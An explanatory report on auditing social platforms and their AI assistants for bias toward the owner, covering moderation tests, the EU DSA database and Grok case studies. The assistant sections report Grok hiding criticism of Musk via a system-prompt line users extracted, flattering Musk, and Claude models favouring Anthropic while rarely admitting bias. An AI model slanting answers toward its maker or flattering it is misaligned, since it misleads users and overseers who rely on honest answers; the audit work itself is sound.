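The conditional rank test is easy to apply to politics, since it is essentially the regression of exposure on owner-linked posts described earlier. It has the same weakness there, because the appeal that the data don't capture is at least as hard to measure for a politician as for a battery.

The outcome test is harder to apply to a feed like X's. A purchase is good evidence that the shopper wanted the product, but a reply to a politician may express support or anger. A post by Musk might get fewer likes than others in the same position and still belong there under X's rules because it gets more replies. A researcher could address this by combining likes, replies and other reactions using the weights X published in August 2026, then checking whether owner-linked posts score lower per viewer than other posts in the same position. This would test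 X against its own account of how it ranks posts. The posts would have to come from the same users' feeds, because a personalised feed shows each author's posts to a different audience. The researcher would also need to know how each user reacted.

Public counts allow only a crude version of this test, such as the finding that Musk's likes per view lagged behind those of the comparison accounts after July 2024. That average doesn't show how borderline posts did, and a lower bar would be visible only in those posts.

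Reimers and Waldfogel's definition of bias doesn't transfer to political news, because it depends on what is best for buyers and sellers together, and political news has no agreed equivalent.

Of these methods, link timing carries over best to other targets, because an auditor could time links to rival candidates' donation pages, or to newspapers that support and oppose the owner, without knowing what users like. However, it detects only what the platform does to the link itself. If an owner demoted every post containing the link, timing would not reveal it, because the few people who saw a post and clicked would still arrive in 39 milliseconds.

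## Testing whether moderation follows the published rules

To audit moderation, researchers have to collect posts before the platform acts on them or publish test posts of their own. They can still measure a slow link or a badly ranked post, but a removed post is usually gone before anyone outside the platform has recorded it. When a platform quietly reduces a post's visibility, even the author may not find out.

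### Archiving posts before they disappear

The simplest test is to save a large set of posts or accounts, wait, and check which ones are gone. *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter* (2020) did this with "follow trains", in which partisan users broke Twitter's rules by posting lists of accounts for everyone to follow. The researchers identified the accounts in February 2020 and looked them up again on 6 January 2021. Twitter had suspended 22.6% of the "conductors", who ran the trains, and 14.8% of the "riders" on their lists. Another 7.7% of the conductors' accounts had been deleted, so about 70% were still on Twitter.

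The researchers had identified the rule-breakers first, so they could see the cases where Twitter did nothing. They could not have used an existing archive of tweets, because it no longer included the suspended and deleted accounts.

An auditor looking for owner-directed bias would fix a list of the owner's allies and critics in advance and archive their posts. Frequent checks help because a platform may remove a post within minutes, before a weekly archive would capture it. The auditor should also record any notice that appears in a missing post's place, to help distinguish the platform's removals from users' own deletions.

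### Counting enforcement per violation

Comparing the number of removals or suspensions on each side is misleading if one side breaks the rules more often. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines this base-rate problem using 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half with the hashtag #Trump2020 and half with #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded what the users shared in the month before the election and checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. The figures below come from MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), except for the last row, which is the first row divided by the second.

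| | Trump hashtag | Biden hashtag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts suspended by July 2021 | 19.6% | 4.5% | 4.4 |
| Links to low-quality news sites (Biden group = 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Suspensions relative to low-quality links | 4.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Trump supporters were suspended about 9% more often per low-quality link shared than the other group. With 4,500 accounts in each group, the 95% range runs from about 6% less often to 26% more often, and it would be wider if it allowed for error in the fourfold difference in links. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced almost the whole gap in suspensions.

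One objection is that people disagree about what counts as misinformation. The researchers partly answered it by having professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate 60 news sites. Both sets of ratings showed the fourfold difference.

Other measures of violations give a different ratio. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used Community Notes, the system in which X's users attach corrections to posts if raters with different views agree. Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many of these corrections as Democrats' posts. Putting 2.3 in the table instead of 4 would make suspensions per violation almost twice as high for Trump supporters. This calculation combines data from different years and users, so it is a poor estimate of Twitter's behaviour in 2020, but it shows how much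 the answer depends on how researchers count violations.

Sharing low-quality links is also only a proxy for rule-breaking. It did not necessarily violate a rule, and Twitter suspended accounts for spam and threats as well. *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension* (2021) found that accounts suspended after the same election had more apparent violations than other accounts on every factor it tested. That is consistent with neutral enforcement, but it doesn't show whether Twitter treated equally bad accounts on each side the same way. Mosleh and his colleagues also don't claim to have ruled out bias.

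Suspensions are hard to analyse because a platform may suspend an account only after repeated violations. For example, a neutral rule might suspend an account on its fifth violation. If violations occur at random, this rule suspends 0.4% of accounts in a group that averages one violation per account, and 37% in a group that averages four. The second group has four times as many violations per account but about 100 times the suspension rate. An auditor who divided the ratio of suspension rates by the ratio of violations would wrongly conclude that the platform was 25 times harsher on the second group.

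Decisions about single posts are easier to compare:

enforcement per violation = rule-breaking posts removed ÷ all rule-breaking posts

Here is an invented example.

| | Owner's allies | Owner's critics |
|---|---|---|
| Posts archived | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that break the rule | 400 | 100 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 120 | 60 |
| Enforcement per violation | 30% | 60% |

A critic who broke the rule was twice as likely to lose the post as an ally of the owner who broke it, even though the platform could point out that it removed twice as many posts by allies as by critics. The people who label the posts should not know who wrote them or whether the platform removed them. Auditors should also check for removed posts that broke no rule, because an owner can also hurt critics by having those posts removed.

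### Submitting matched posts and reports

Two real violations are never quite the same, so a platform can usually find a reason to treat them differently. Auditors can remove most of those reasons by writing pairs of posts that differ only in whom they favour. One post might call the platform's owner a liar who belongs in prison, and the other say the same about an equally famous rival. The auditors publish the posts from similar accounts, assigned at random, and leave a few days between them so the platform doesn't treat the second as spam.

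In a hypothetical test, a platform moderates 500 pairs of posts, each with one attack on the owner and one on a rival. It removes both posts in 60 pairs, neither in 400, only the attack on the owner in 30, and only the attack on the rival in ten. Under a neutral rule, either post would be equally likely to be the one removed in each of the last 40 pairs, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about 0.2% of the time. The auditor should repeat the test with several rivals, since a platform may have a good reason to protect one particular person, such as a recent threat.

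Posting hundreds of insults adds to the abuse on the platform. Testers can instead report existing posts, pairing those that attack the owner with similar ones that attack a rival, and record which ones the platform removes and how quickly. These pairs match less closely than ones written for the test, and other users may already have reported some of the posts.

Published tests of this kind are rare. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) describes a related study of YouTube, which used existing comments to test whether a video's political leaning affected how YouTube moderated the comments below it. The study found evidence of bias under one of its two hypotheses but not the other. Researchers could also have used matched uploads to test the complaints about suppression that followed TikTok's US sale.

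### Probing Twitter accounts for shadow bans

In July 2018 Twitter denied that it shadow banned users and described some known problems as bugs that it had fixed. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan tested whether random bugs could explain the restrictions they found in April 2020. Their program counted an account as banned if Twitter's search suggestions never offered it, if a search for its exact name did not find it, or if Twitter replaced its posts with a notice that they were unavailable. These checks cannot detect when Twitter ranks a post lower in people's feeds, so they probably miss some restrictions.

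The researchers checked more than 2.5 million profiles. They started with random accounts, celebrities, suspected bots and members of the French parliament, then followed each account's replies and retweets to the accounts around it. On average, 2.34% of accounts in the random users' networks were banned, compared with 0.50% in the politicians' networks.

If a bug strikes every user with the same probability μ, the number of banned accounts in a network of n accounts follows a binomial distribution:

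P(k banned) = C(n, k) × μᵏ × (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k accounts from n. The researchers set μ at 2.34%, the average share of banned accounts in the random users' networks. A network of 703 accounts should then contain about 16 banned ones. One network of that size contained about 319, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³¹⁵ under the model. Accounts that had interacted with a banned account were also about four times as likely as average to be banned (9.3%).

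The researchers then tried a model in which bans spread between accounts like an infection. In its best-fitting version, 1.5% of accounts start out banned, and each has about a 10% chance of passing the ban to each neighbour. This model fitted the clusters much better. The researchers used it only to measure how strongly the bans clustered, not to describe literally how Twitter worked.

Le Merrer and colleagues convincingly rule out a bug that affects users evenly, but real bugs often affect some users more than others. A faulty spam filter might mostly catch accounts that post in one language or share many videos, and because those accounts tend to interact with each other, the bans would cluster. A deliberate and reasonable policy against spammers would also produce clusters. The researchers could predict bans with 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, from public profile data such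 as the number of images and videos posted. This suggests that the bans were related to how people used Twitter, but either an uneven bug or a deliberate policy could explain that.

An auditor could look for owner-directed bias by running similar checks on the owner's critics and on accounts that behave the same way but never mention the owner. A higher ban rate among the critics would be much stronger evidence of bias than clustering. The checks would have to work on X's current search and reply pages, which may have changed since 2020.

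### TikTok and topics sensitive to China

The most disputed moderation studies concern TikTok, which is suspected of favoring the Chinese state because of that state's power over ByteDance, its parent company. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) compared the number of posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Instagram had roughly two posts for each one on TikTok under hashtags about pop culture or American politics, but 11 under those about the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority whom China has detained in large numbers), 15 for Taiwan and 38 for Tibet. The institute, an American group that works with Rutgers University, saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests.

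Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised two objections, which Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* endorsed. Instagram began in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had years of extra posts about older controversies. TikTok's users are also younger, and people who were children during the 2008 unrest in Tibet may have little interest in it.

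Instagram is older than TikTok, which could explain some of the ratios better than others. If the true ratio since 2017 were an ordinary 2 to 1, about 95% of Instagram's Tibet posts would have to predate TikTok to produce the overall ratio of 37.7 to 1 (35.7 ÷ 37.7). That is a large share, but interest in Tibet did peak before TikTok's launch. For the Uyghurs the share would be 82% (9.1 ÷ 11.1), which is hard to believe because most news coverage of the detention camps came after 2017. The difference in users' ages might still account for part of the Uyghur gap.

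A more basic weakness of hashtag counts is that they measure what people posted, and a platform can hide a post without changing the count. A low count may mean that TikTok removed posts, or that few people wrote them. The institute also found 225 million TikTok posts under #standwithkashmir, about ten times the total for all the other political hashtags in its sample. The institute thought this could hardly have happened without TikTok's knowledge, but a counting error or automated posting seems at least as likely.

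TikTok has called the study debunked. But a Canadian MP pointed out, in an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, that the institute had copied its method from TikTok. A month earlier, TikTok had compared its hashtags with Instagram's to defend itself against accusations of anti-Israel bias. TikTok's earlier use of the method is embarrassing for the company but doesn't make the method any better.

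Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues looked at search results instead in a follow-up, *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users’ beliefs* (2025). In July 2024 they opened 24 accounts on each of three platforms, posing as American 16-year-olds, and collected up to 300 results for each of four search terms. Analysts labelled 3,435 videos.

| Search term | Critical of China: TikTok | Critical: Instagram | Critical: YouTube | Irrelevant: TikTok |
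|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 20% | 57% | 65% | 46% |
| Tibet | 5% | 32% | 12% | 31% |
| Uyghur | 11% | 84% | 19% | 60% |
| Xinjiang | 2% | 17% | 22% | 69% |

TikTok returned the smallest share of critical videos for every term. Popularity did not seem to explain this. On TikTok, critical videos averaged four times as many likes as pro-China ones, but the searches returned three times as many pro-China videos. Dividing the ratio of pro-China to critical videos by the ratio of their average likes gives 12 for TikTok, 3.9 for Instagram and 2.5 for YouTube. By this measure, all three platforms returned more pro-China videos than likes would justify, and the excess was largest on TikTok.

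The measure has the same base-rate problem, because it doesn't account for how many videos of each kind existed. If tourism companies and paid influencers upload ten cheerful videos about Xinjiang for every critical one, a neutral search engine will return mostly cheerful ones, even if the critical ones are more popular. The study also had no control topics, such as Kurdistan or the Rohingya, which would have shown whether TikTok's search returns many irrelevant videos for any obscure political subject.

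TikTok spokesperson Michael Hughes called the work a "flawed experiment" designed to reach a predetermined conclusion, and said that fake accounts do not reflect real users' experience, according to Tech.co's *As US Ban Looms, TikTok Accused of Being ‘Vehicle for Chinese Propaganda’*. The objection about fake accounts does little to explain the gap between platforms, because the researchers used them on all three. Finkelstein and colleagues did not pre-register the study, and they call the findings preliminary until independent teams replicate them.

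Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026), in *Algorithm Manipulation*, ran similar searches in Polish from July to October 2025, recording the first 20 results twice a week. They found that 1% of the results for "Xinjiang" criticised China, compared with 77% of those for "Tiananmen Square massacre". The wording of the searches probably explains much of the difference. "Xinjiang" is a place name that brings up travel videos, while anyone who uses the word "massacre" is probably already critical. In the American study, searches for "Tiananmen" alone returned far less criticism.

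Krzyśpiak and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have deliberately "sacrificed" the Tiananmen topic to look objective. By that reasoning, either little criticism or a lot of it would count as evidence of manipulation, and no result could count against the theory. Their study also has no comparison platform, so it can't show that TikTok differs from its rivals.

The strongest evidence of a decision comes from inside the company. In 2019 the Guardian reported that TikTok had instructed its moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square and other topics sensitive to the Chinese government. The report establishes that TikTok once had such a rule, but not that it was still in force when researchers ran their searches in 2024 and 2025. The search results are consistent with continued suppression, but they would be much more persuasive if the researchers had included control topics and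 counted the available videos.

### The EU's record of moderation decisions

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must give the affected user a statement of reasons whenever it removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends an account. Article 24(5) also requires the platform to send the statement to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. This second duty has applied to the largest platforms since September 2023 and to more platforms since February 2024. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that each statement must specify the type of restriction, whether the platform used automation, and whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms.

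*Automated Transparency* (2024) estimates that more than 99.8% of the statements cite the platform's terms. In principle, the database is therefore a huge record of how platforms apply their stated policies. *Trading nuance for scale?*, which collected 439 million statements from eight platforms over four months, concludes that researchers and campaigners can use the database despite its shortcomings.

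Other audits are less encouraging. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million records from eight platforms and found the most inconsistencies in X's. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews several more audits. One of these, *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025), found that nearly half of the platforms studied gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. Another found that TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. The database can't show whether X enforces its rules less, reports less of what it does, or has fewer violations to deal with.

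The categories overlap. One covers any "other violation" of a platform's terms, and Ranucci and colleagues point out that every breach of the terms fits that description. Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which other categories also cover. If a platform moves a type of decision from one category to another, the published counts will change even if its moderation stays the same.

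The biggest problem for detecting owner-directed bias is that platforms file a statement only when they act on a post. In the invented example above, the database would contain 180 statements, covering 120 posts by allies and 60 by critics, but nothing about the 320 rule-breaking posts that the platform left up. Nobody could tell from the database whether an ally with no statements had followed the rules or been exempted from them. For privacy reasons, the database also leaves out the content of the restricted posts, so nobody can tell from it which of the 180 criticised the owner.

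Platforms' accuracy figures have a similar gap. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate. Researchers would also need its precision (the share of removals that were correct) and its recall (the share of violations that the platform caught). TikTok (2026) says that it applies its rules consistently, but its accuracy figure covers only the videos it removed. That figure does not measure recall, so it would not reveal whether the platform favoured allies by leaving up their violations.

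Zornetta (2026) observes that transparency reports can guide public policy only if what platforms report can be reliably verified. Auditors can verify these reports with matched test posts. When a platform removes or demotes a test post in the EU, the auditor should receive a statement of reasons and find a corresponding entry in the database. If test posts repeatedly lose visibility and no statement arrives, the platform is either hiding restrictions or ranking the posts low for some other reason. Posting the same text from several accounts would help distinguish these two explanations.

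### When a language model applies the written policy

When a platform moderates with a language model that works from written rules, auditors can now give the published policy and an archive of posts to a similar model. They can then look for cases where the similar model's decisions differ from the platform's. If most of the differences favour the owner, the platform may be giving its model instructions that are missing from the published policy.

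However, models and people can interpret the same policy very differently. Ranucci and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 match passages from platforms' terms to the database's categories, then compared its labels on 75 passages with those of one researcher on the team. Only 30% of the model's labels matched the researcher's, and the model found 43% of the labels the researcher had chosen. Matching rules to categories is a different task from judging posts, and one person's reading is a weak standard. Still, an auditor should check a model against several human readers before relying on it to count violations.

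Labelling errors can make a neutral platform look biased. Suppose allies and critics each write 100 posts that break a rule, and the platform removes 50 from each group. If the auditor's model also wrongly flags 100 harmless posts by allies, the platform will appear to remove 25% of the allies' violations and 50% of the critics'.

Matched posts avoid this problem because nobody has to label them, but the test needs some changes. A language model may judge the same post differently on different occasions, so the auditor should include pairs of identical posts to measure how often that happens. Because the model may also see the author's profile, the auditor can publish the same text from accounts that differ only in how they describe their view of the owner. Staff can rewrite a prompt in minutes, so finding no bias one month is weak evidence that there will be none the next. The auditor would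 have to repeat the test regularly, especially after the owner quarrels publicly with someone.

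## Testing AI assistants that answer and summarise for users

Matched questions can test an AI assistant much as matched posts test moderation. Platforms now have assistants that summarise posts, choose sources and answer questions about the news. X's assistant is xAI's Grok, which also ranks X's feed. An assistant could favour the owner by omitting a damaging report, citing friendlier sources, or excusing conduct it would condemn in someone else. An assistant is easier to test than a feed because an auditor can ask a question hundreds of times, change one name and ask again.

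### How an assistant could come to favour its owner

The quickest way to bias an assistant is through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company sends to the model with every question. As with moderation prompts, one added sentence can be enough. Users don't normally see the system prompt, though they can sometimes get the model to repeat it.

Favouritism that comes from training is harder to trace. After a model has learned from a huge collection of text, companies usually have people or other models score its answers, then train it further to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. A company could tell its raters to mark down criticism of the owner, but a model could also come to favour its owner by accident. For example, Finke and Casper (2026) suggest in *Corporate Loyalty* that training data might include employees' internal writing, which may be unusually positive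 about the company.

An assistant that searches the web also depends on the pages it finds. An owner could steer it towards friendly outlets, but its sources can also be skewed for reasons unrelated to the owner's interests. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI the profiles of invented Japanese voters and asked which party to vote for. When the profiles included left-leaning policy positions, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party far more often, though none of the three companies had an obvious reason to favour it. According to Stanford APARC, the researchers traced this pattern to the party's newspaper, which AI search tools can read freely, while Japan's major news outlets block them.

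Finally, a model may infer what its maker would like. A system prompt usually names the company that built the model, and the training data contains plenty about who runs that company. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this by assigning models an identity and measuring how they rated the chief executives of AI companies. The assigned identity significantly shifted the ratings in three of four comparisons, and the fourth moved in the expected direction. Such favouritism isn't owner-directed bias as defined here if nobody at the company intended it, but it is harder to call accidental once the owner knows about it and leaves it in place.

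### Grok and Elon Musk

eWeek reports that in February 2025 a user asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print the instructions it followed when choosing sources. These included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that a recent recruit from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

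This is the clearest of the Grok cases. The instruction protected the owner and contradicted Musk's description of Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". If Babuschkin's account is right, nobody ordered the change, but an employee who shields the owner from criticism is arguably still acting for him. The effect on users is much less certain. VentureBeat reports that the user who posted the screenshots briefly got Grok to criticise both men anyway, and nobody seems to have measured how many answers the instruction changed.

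In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible summary of Grok's reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions* reports another user's test in which 54 of the 64 citations were about Musk. The Decoder describes similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment.

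Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. Changing the question from "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long comparison of both sides instead. Willison guessed that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, inferred whose opinion to give from the fact that xAI had built it. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

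The wording test supports that explanation, because a secret order to follow Musk on Israel would presumably have applied to both versions of the question. The printed prompt is weaker evidence, because xAI's published prompts were not always complete. That same month xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies on a line in Grok's prompt, and Willison found that the line did not appear in the published prompt history. The July fix did, however, give outside auditors a published rule about Musk's opinions that was specific enough to test.

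Four months later, Grok's public replies on X began to flatter Musk, rating him fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with trick questions. Some probably had, but MobileSyrup (2025) reports that Grok also named Musk when a journalist simply asked for the single greatest person in history. According to Grok's published system prompt, the model tended to echo its creators' public remarks, mirroring Musk was not the desired policy, and a fix to the underlying model was planned. This suggests a problem in the model itself, not just in users' prompts.

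Many of the replies disappeared from X. Moore reports for the British broadcaster LBC that Grok then stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people. The flattery made Musk a target of jokes, so probably no one ordered it in that form. A subtler bias, such as giving the benefit of the doubt to Musk more often than to other people, would have been much more useful to him, and users would have been unlikely to notice it.

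### Swapping the owner for someone else

To find subtle favouritism, an auditor can ask the same question about the owner and about a comparable person or company. But the honest answers may differ. Musk and Jeff Bezos, for example, have done different things, so a model that judges them differently may be right.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a question whose correct answer could not depend on which company was named. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its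 estimate was biased, so asking a model whether it is being fair cannot replace the test. The researchers caution against using the results to rank companies, because they developed most of their tests on Claude.

The auditor needs to run each prompt several times, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Another user who put Willison's question to Grok got "Palestine". The auditor should also put every question to rival companies' models. If those models' answers are just as gentle on the owner, the reason may be the facts or the general tone of news coverage.

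The auditor should save the full answer, every search and every source, because the company may delete public replies and the sources can reveal a skew that isn't visible in the answer. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) recorded the types of sources that six developers' chatbots cited in answers about American elections. It used the default consumer models. A consumer app may have different instructions and search settings from the API that developers use, so testing the app gives a better picture of what the public sees. The API is better for finding causes because the auditor controls more of the settings. When Grok was flattering Musk, VentureBeat noted that xAI had not made clear whether the version it sold to developers differed from the one on X.

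In a hypothetical test, an auditor writes 200 short news reports about questionable conduct by a business leader. Each has two versions, one naming the platform's owner and the other an equally famous executive. The auditor shows both versions to the platform's assistant and to a rival model, five times each, and asks whether the conduct was acceptable. This produces 4,000 answers. Graders who can't see which person was named or which model answered then count the answers that excuse the conduct.

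| | Owner | Other executive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's assistant | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Rival model | 48% | 45% | 3 points |

favour to the owner = 18 − 3 = 15 points

To find the margin of error, the auditor calculates this figure separately for each of the 200 reports. Suppose the 200 results have a standard deviation of 60 points. The standard error is then 60 ÷ √200, or 4.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 4.2, or about 7 to 23 points. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent would give 9 to 21 points, which is too narrow because answers about the same report resemble one another.

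The interval excludes zero, so chance probably doesn't explain the assistant's greater leniency towards the owner. The rival model also needs scrutiny, because its maker may have reasons to dislike the owner. For instance, Musk and OpenAI's executives have feuded for years. In this example the rival treats the two people almost alike, so most of the 15 points must come from the platform's assistant. Using several rivals would make that conclusion safer.

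The auditor can then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time through the API.

| Change | Likely cause if the gap disappears |
|---|---|
| Give every model the same saved pages to read instead of letting it search | Choice of sources |
| Remove or replace the system prompt, if the company allows it | Hidden instructions |
| Tell the model that another company built it | Inference from the maker's identity |

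If the gap remains after all three changes, training is the most likely cause. None of these tests can show whether the company intended the result.

### A 2026 audit of seven companies' models

Finke and Casper carried out the largest test of this kind. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, including Grok's praise of Hitler and lawsuits against OpenAI, and used 25 question templates to ask 21 models about them. Other models graded how favourable each answer was to the company, on scales from 1 to 5. In simplified form, the researchers then estimated:

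favourability = model's usual tone + story's usual tone + question + grader + θ × (story is about the model's own company)

This accounts for the possibility that Grok answers favourably about every company, or that xAI's scandals are worse than other companies'. The remaining effect, θ, is how much more favourably a company's models answer about that company. θ would be 1 if the models gave the most favourable answers possible about their own company and the least favourable possible about all the others.

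| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

xAI's figure is equivalent to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale (0.148 × 4), four times OpenAI's. The researchers pre-registered the main analysis, and they found no sign that the graders favoured their own makers. One way a model can protect its maker is to doubt the story. A keyword search found signs of such doubt in 22% of the Claude models' answers about Anthropic, but in only 9% of their answers about other companies.

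The measure is relative, so if other companies' models were unfairly harsh on xAI, Grok would look biased towards xAI even if it were fair. The researchers also used the API, so their results don't show how Grok treats xAI's scandals on X itself. They offer three possible causes, which their data cannot distinguish: a deliberate choice by the company, a side effect of training, and a goal that the model developed without anyone intending it. But the results for Google, Meta and Alibaba show that a company can build a capable model without this bias, which makes it more reasonable to ask the other four for an explanation.

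Broader audits of accuracy are less helpful for detecting owner-directed bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because this figure combines all three kinds of failure, it can't show whether any of them helped a chatbot's owner.

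### The Convovo election study

On 21 October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races in the American midterm elections. It used the developer API with web search on, asked about each race three times, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the study, says that Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT the Democrat 97% of the time. Those percentages exclude refusals and other candidates. The full counts below are from 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*, or are calculated by subtraction from the figures there.

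| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |

These percentages show which way each model leans but not how strongly, because a forced choice exaggerates small preferences. A model that rated every Democrat very slightly above every Republican would choose the Democrat 100% of the time. Sampling error is small. Even if Grok gave the same answer all three times in every race, the 95% range around its 92% would be only about 89% to 95%.

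Grok's 92% skew suited Musk, who had given more than $445 million to support Republicans in these elections. GPT's skew was at least as large, at 97%, but had no such obvious link to the interests of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has supported more Republicans in recent years and said he was not putting money into the 2026 elections. If a skew that large can arise without an owner who clearly wants it, the match between Grok's skew and Musk's interests is weak evidence that Musk caused the skew.

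The models' sources offer a better clue. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23%, and X for 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three. xAI and OpenAI could therefore each have a commercial reason for their model's choice of sources, separate from any political one. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of text that the researchers had not written and could not read. This text might have been instructions about politics or routine directions for using the search tool.

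Tapan Parikh, the Cornell University professor who leads Convovo, later repeated the test in 30 races with search switched off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT chose the Democrat in 24. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean was in the model itself and that Grok's came from its searches. The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, but Grok's refusals don't show that it has no preference. In a larger run without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. As 林 points out, the version without search also changed the information given about candidates, so it can't isolate the effect of searching. Giving both models the same saved pages would be a fairer test.

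OpenAI objected that Convovo's test, which used a developer API and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. This is a good objection to any claim about ordinary users, because both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question, but it does not explain why the model favoured one side so heavily when it did answer. Parikh also said that the apps later gave recommendations in response to simple prompts, and that these largely matched the earlier results. SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, did not respond to TechCrunch in time for publication.

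Primary elections would test for owner direction more sharply, because the candidates belong to the same party. An auditor could list the Republican primaries in which Musk backed a candidate and ask several companies' models to choose between the candidates in each. If Grok favoured Musk's candidates over equally popular Republicans and the other models did not, a general lean towards Republicans could not explain the difference.

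## Getting data by law and checking what the platform hands over

X's log of ranking changes and its scores for individual posts could settle much of the argument about Musk's reach in July 2024, but X keeps them private. In the EU, Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal claim to data held by very large online platforms. It offers one route to public data and a much more demanding one to internal records.

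### Public data

Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for data that anyone can see on its site or app, such as posts and view counts. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and request only what they need to study a systemic risk in the EU. The DSA's list of systemic risks includes harm to elections, public debate and fundamental rights. Applicants don't need a university post, so non-profit groups can apply. The platform must give access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible.

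This route would suit a study like Graham and Andrejevic's, which needed view counts for several accounts over many months. The data would not show whether those views came from the For You feed, because X doesn't publish that.

Platforms vary in how readily they grant access. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Open Sesame?*, report that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. They also report that decisions took an average of 69 days at X, 32 at TikTok and 13 at YouTube, but these figures come from applicants' own accounts of only 33 applications, three of them to YouTube.

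### Non-public data

A researcher who wants to learn how X's ranking system treated a particular post must request non-public data under Article 40(4). The procedure follows detailed rules in a delegated act that came into force on 29 October 2025. Applicants must meet the conditions for public data, belong to a research organisation such as a university, and promise to publish their results free of charge. These requirements exclude most journalists and campaign groups. Researchers outside the EU can apply if they study a risk within it.

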